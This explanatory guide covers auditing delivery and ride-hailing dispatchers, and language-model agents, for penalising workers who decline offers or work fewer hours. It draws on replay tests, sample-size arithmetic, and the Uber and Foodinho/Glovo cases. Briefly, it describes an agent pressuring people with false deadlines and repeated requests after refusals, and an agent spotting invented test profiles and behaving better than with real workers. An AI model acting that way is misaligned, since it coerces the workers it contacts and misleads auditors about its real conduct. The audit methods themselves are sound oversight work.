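Developers training a language-model agent should write about as many training pairs that penalize holding back offers as pairs that penalize pressing people to accept them, and should score the two kinds of mistake separately. If the agent is still unsure what a person wants during hours they have said they are free, it should make the offer and let them decide.

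## Auditing whether a dispatcher penalises a slower pace

Training a dispatcher to respect the pace a courier chooses doesn't guarantee that it will, and couriers can't tell from a few quiet evenings whether it does. An *audit* checks the dispatcher's decisions systematically. The best tests require access to the company's logs and software.

### Replaying old jobs

The most direct test is to replay past decisions. The auditor takes, say, 10,000 logged jobs, picks one nearby courier for each, and runs the dispatcher twice per job, changing only that courier's record of declines. Under the invariance condition, this change shouldn't affect the courier's chance of being offered the job.

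Suppose these couriers get 1,000 offers when their records show no declines and 900 when their records show that they declined half of recent offers. Nothing else changed, so the recorded declines must account for the loss of a tenth of their offers. The auditor should also compare the couriers' scores, because a slightly lower score may make no difference on a busy evening, when everyone gets work, but a large difference on a quiet one.

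A replay needs the exact version of the software and the full list of couriers it considered. If an earlier filter had already dropped people who decline a lot, they won't be on that list, and the test will show no penalty. The test also covers only one decision at a time, so it would miss a dispatcher that times good jobs to keep couriers working late.

### Searching for proxies

If the auditor changes only a courier's record of declined offers, any proxies for the courier's pace stay in place. A proxy does harm only if it reveals a courier's pace and also affects their offers, so the auditor needs to check both. The auditor can train a simple model to guess each courier's weekly hours or acceptance rate from the dispatcher's other inputs, then swap the most revealing inputs between couriers and replay the jobs to see whether their offers change.

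Some proxies are hard to foresee. Foodinho, which runs the delivery app Glovo in Italy, told inspectors that it allocated orders partly by how much charge a rider's phone had left, according to a decision by Italy's data-protection authority (Garante Privacy, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024*, 2024). This is sensible because a rider with a dead phone can't find the customer, but a low battery may also indicate that the rider is near the end of a long shift.

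Swapping inputs one at a time can miss a penalty that depends on a combination of them. It can also create impossible couriers, such as one with five lifetime deliveries and three years of ratings, and how the dispatcher treats them reveals little about how it treats real people. Swapping related inputs together reduces both problems. Even then, the test can't show whether a proxy is justified, for example whether completed orders reflect skill well enough to stand in for it.

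### Comparing workers after a break

An auditor can also look at what happens to real workers. Suppose two couriers have similar records and work in the same area at the same hours, and one takes ten days off. Before the break, both get 3.0 offers per hour online. Afterwards, the one who rested gets 2.6 and the other gets 2.9. Then

apparent cost of the break = (3.0 − 2.6) − (3.0 − 2.9) = 0.3 offers an hour

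The auditor would need many such pairs, and the couriers may still differ in ways that affect their offers. Someone recovering from an illness, for example, may ride more slowly or go home early. The timing of changes in offers can help rule out this explanation. With a score like Platform X's, which adds up points over thirty days, a ten-day break should reduce offers for about twenty days after the courier returns. The effect should then fade over the next ten days, as the days off drop out of the total. The effects of illness are unlikely to follow that schedule. A company could test for the penalty more reliably by holding a lottery for ten days of paid leave and comparing winners with losers.

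This test misses people who took a break and never came back. It can also exaggerate the loss, because some of the offers that one courier loses may go to the other. The result also depends on how the score counts time. Foodinho's score covered the last 28 days on which a rider had used the app, so a holiday may have had little effect on a rider's score, while working short days would have lowered it.

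### How many hours an auditor needs

Waiting times vary so much that a small audit can easily miss a real penalty. A common rule of thumb is

driver-hours per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ gap)²

where the standard deviation measures how much waiting times vary. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that exists and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't. At Platform X, drivers without priority waited 2.14 minutes more per hour than favoured drivers, with a standard deviation of 14.32. The auditor therefore needs 16 × (14.32 ÷ 2.14)², or about 716 driver-hours in each group. With only 100 in each group, the chance of detecting the gap would be about 18%, so finding nothing would mean very little.

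The rule assumes that the hours are independent, but hours from the same driver resemble each other. If each driver supplies *m* hours, the auditor should multiply the total by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *r* is 0 if a driver's hours are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 if they are identical. With 20 hours per driver and an assumed *r* of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The auditor then needs about 2,080 hours in each group, from 104 drivers. With only five hours from each driver, about 1,000 hours would be enough, but they would have to come from 200 drivers.

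If the true gap were 30% smaller, the auditor would need about twice as many hours of data to detect it. Collecting them is easy with a company's logs but difficult for a union that relies on volunteers.

### Testing an agent that writes to people

A language-model agent may change its decision because of one phrase in an application. An auditor can test for this by writing pairs of profiles that match in skill, price and availability for the job but differ in pace. For a Friday delivery, the auditor could vary reply times and days off in ways that don't affect the job, so that one worker usually replies within minutes and is free every day, while the other replies in the evenings and takes Wednesdays off.

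The auditor then asks the agent to choose between them for 400 similar jobs, reversing the order of the profiles half the time in case the agent favours whichever it reads first. An agent with no preference would choose each worker about 200 times. Chance alone would rarely take either count outside 180 to 220, so 230 choices for the always-available worker would be good evidence of a bias.

A test with invented profiles only covers the differences the auditor thought to include. An agent may also recognise that the profiles are invented and behave better than it does with real people. Using real applications, with the workers' consent and a few details changed, would make that less likely.

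To check for pressure, two reviewers could independently read a random sample of conversations and mark false deadlines, repeated requests after a refusal, reminders of past refusals, and messages sent outside a person's stated hours. They need the job records to know whether a deadline was real, and whole conversations because a message that seems polite on its own may be pressure if it is the fourth that day. Some people will have received no messages, so the reviewers should also compare the people the agent contacted with everyone who was suitable and free.

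### What Uber drivers' own data revealed

Outsiders can get data through workers' legal right, in the UK and the EU, to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study, used this right to examine Uber's pay in the UK. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, requested the data on behalf of the 258 drivers who took part. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, and the data covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Drivers and organisers helped choose what to measure.

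Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and other parts of the UK followed by that summer. Under this system, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Binns and colleagues compared the periods before and after the change:

- Average pay per hour, including time spent waiting for requests, fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after adjusting for inflation.
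- Of the 114 drivers with records covering both the year before and the year after, 93 earned less per hour.
- Uber's average cut stayed at 25%, but its median cut rose to 29%, and it took more than half of some fares.
- In most months since the start of 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a request than carrying passengers.

Pay fell by 14% with waiting time included in the calculation but by only 3% without it, so most of the loss came from longer waits.

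Before the study appeared, press reports said that Uber sometimes took as much as 47% of a fare. An Uber spokesman replied that the company's share wasn't that high when averaged over a week, and that it had been stable for many years. The unchanged average supports the claim of stability. But Uber was taking a larger share of expensive fares and a smaller share of cheap ones, so its revenue per hour of driving, after paying drivers, rose by 38%.

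The study can't show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in hourly pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. The drivers in the study were volunteers, who may have been unhappier with Uber than most.

The study provides less evidence about penalties for declining. Drivers whose hourly pay held steady or rose had slightly higher acceptance rates than the others. A penalty for declining could explain this, but so could some drivers getting better offers and accepting more of them. There was no clear difference in hours worked between the two groups, which is mild evidence against a large reward for long hours, though the first group had only 21 drivers.

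### Pooling workers' records

Worker Info Exchange's collection is one example of a *data pool*, in which workers combine their records to find patterns that no individual could see. Binns and colleagues describe two others. Shipt Calculator, built with worker groups, let Shipt delivery workers in the United States share information about their pay, which showed that a new pay algorithm had affected them unevenly. FairFare collects American drivers' records to estimate how much of each fare Uber keeps. It influenced a Colorado law that requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers the fare, distance and direction of a trip before they accept it.

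A pool could also test the common suspicion that the dispatcher holds back offers after a decline. It could compare how long a member waits for the next offer after declining one with the wait of another member who is idle on the same street and hasn't declined anything. Both would face the same local demand, so longer waits after declines would be much better evidence than one driver's impression. But the pool would need many members in the same places, and they would have to record every offer.

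### Foodinho's scores, hidden and visible

The inspections of Foodinho show what a regulator can learn with access to a company's systems. Italy's data protection authority imposed its first fine on the company, of €2.6 million, in June 2021. According to Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, an "excellence" score decided which riders could book delivery slots first, and a system called Jarvis allocated the orders. Hodge, a business journalist, reported that the scoring formula could penalise riders for rejecting jobs. The authority ordered Foodinho to check its algorithms' results regularly, and to check for discrimination each time it changed how customer feedback affected scores.

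Researchers from Tracking Exposed examined Glovo's courier app from outside the company. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* reports that they posed as a courier, ran the app on a modified version of Android and analysed the data it sent. They found a rating that matched none of the scores riders could see. Glovo declined to comment on it, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*.

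In July 2023, inspectors found that the servers for Foodinho's app gave every rider in Italy the same hidden rating, 4.5, so the rating didn't affect anyone's chances of getting work. Foodinho first said it didn't know what the number meant, then said it was left over from an older version of the app. A separate database held individual ratings based on customers' feedback, but Foodinho said it didn't use them in Italy. Garante Privacy still found the fixed rating unlawful, because the company was attaching an inaccurate and unnecessary number to each rider.

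The researchers were right that the number existed, but only someone with inside access could find out whether it had any effect. They also found that the app tracked riders outside working hours, which was more serious. A complaint based on their research led to a €5 million fine in November 2024, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*.

The visible score did far more to reward availability. These were its weights in Florence:

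| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 33% |
| Work in the busiest hours, usually Saturday and Sunday dinner | 17% |
| Turning up for booked slots | 5% |

How much riders worked, and when, made up 62% of their Foodinho score. Foodinho also stretched the scores in each city to fill a scale from 0 to 5. If all the riders in a city scored between 4 and 5, one with 4.5 would get 2.5, so small differences could look large. Foodinho said riders chose their hours freely, but its records showed fully booked slots every day in Rome and Milan, so riders who had to book late lost work. In November 2023, a court in Palermo ruled that every part of the score except customer ratings was discriminatory.

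Italian law forbids platforms from excluding riders, or reducing their chances of work, for not accepting a job. Foodinho told inspectors that it never closed accounts for this reason, but its staff had recorded "reassignments" as the reason for some closures. Training slides also described removing a booked slot's guarantee if a rider reassigned every order in it. Garante Privacy concluded that this reduced riders' work, which Foodinho denied. Foodinho uses "reassignment" both for refusing an order and for giving one up after accepting it, so an auditor can't tell from the logs which of the two led to the closures.

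Foodinho also submitted an expert report to show that people, not software, decided to close accounts. The database search behind the report included only closures with an operator's email address attached, so it left out any the software carried out alone. An auditor should therefore write the database searches, or at least read them.

Glovo's pay is now in dispute as well. In August 2026 prosecutors in Milan asked a judge to reject the company's plan to end the judicial supervision imposed in February (Il Post, *Il piano di Glovo per uscire dal controllo giudiziario*, 2026). Glovo had offered to raise pay from €10 to €14 an hour. But the prosecutors argue that an algorithm they can't examine calculates how much working time counts towards pay, and that it leaves out about three hours in every ten (Vinciguerra, *Glovo, la Procura di Milano contro l'algoritmo*, 2026). If they are right, €14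 comes to about €9.80 for each hour actually worked.

### Why a penalty is hard to prove

A penalty for a slow pace consists mainly of offers a worker doesn't receive, and the records workers can obtain from most companies don't cover these. To make such losses traceable, Wang suggests keeping records that link changes in ranking to dates, types of job and the work available at the time.

Software also changes more often than auditors inspect it. In the Uber data, the field for the passenger's fare changed meaning in February 2022 and apparently changed back a year later, so Binns and colleagues couldn't calculate Uber's cut for the year before dynamic pricing. The second Foodinho decision came sixteen months after the last inspection. The EU's two-yearly evaluations would miss most versions of a dispatcher that engineers retrain weekly. A company could instead run the replay test automatically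 before each release and keep old versions so that an auditor can repeat the test.

Audits also put workers' privacy at risk. To compare people after a break, an auditor has to know who was away and when, and those dates may reveal an illness or a strike. Removing names isn't enough, because a month of trips that start on the same street can identify someone. Worker Info Exchange did the initial cleaning of the Uber data on a laptop in its own office, and the Oxford researchers received records with names removed and driver numbers scrambled. An auditor working with a company's logs could run the tests on the company's computers and take away only totals. That protects workers better, but the auditor has to trust that the company has supplied the real software and complete data.

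A company can tune its dispatcher to pass the test. If it knows which proxies the auditor will check, it can make the dispatcher use different ones. The audit's rules should be public, but the company shouldn't know in advance which jobs, dates or proxies the auditor will choose.

### What companies should record and publish

Saving everything about every job would be expensive and intrusive. A random 1% of jobs would be enough for most replays, since a company that handles a million jobs a month would still save 10,000. For each of these, it should keep:

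- the job's time, place and pay, and the version of the dispatcher
- everyone the software considered, including people it filtered out, with their inputs and scores
- who got the offer and what happened next, with separate entries for declines, expired offers, and cancellations and the reasons for them
- for a language-model agent, its instructions, its notes on workers and all its messages about the job

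The company also needs a daily count of each worker's offers and hours online, because without it nobody could compare workers before and after a break. Auditors should have access to the detailed records, and the company should publish a short set of figures every quarter and after any major change to the dispatcher.

| Published measure | How to break it down |
|---|---|
| Offers and waiting time per hour online | By weekly hours and by share of offers declined, for people working in the same areas at the same times |
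| Earnings per hour online, including waiting | The same groups |
| Change in the chance of an offer when only a worker's record of pace changes | By version of the dispatcher, with and without changes to proxies |
| Accounts closed or paused | By reason, and by whether a person made the decision |
| Agents' messages outside stated hours, and deadlines shorter than the job required | As a share of all messages and all deadlines |

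Each figure should come with its margin of error and the number of workers it is based on. Companies should also publish the median and the spread. Uber's average cut didn't change after dynamic pricing, although most of the drivers in the Oxford study were earning less.
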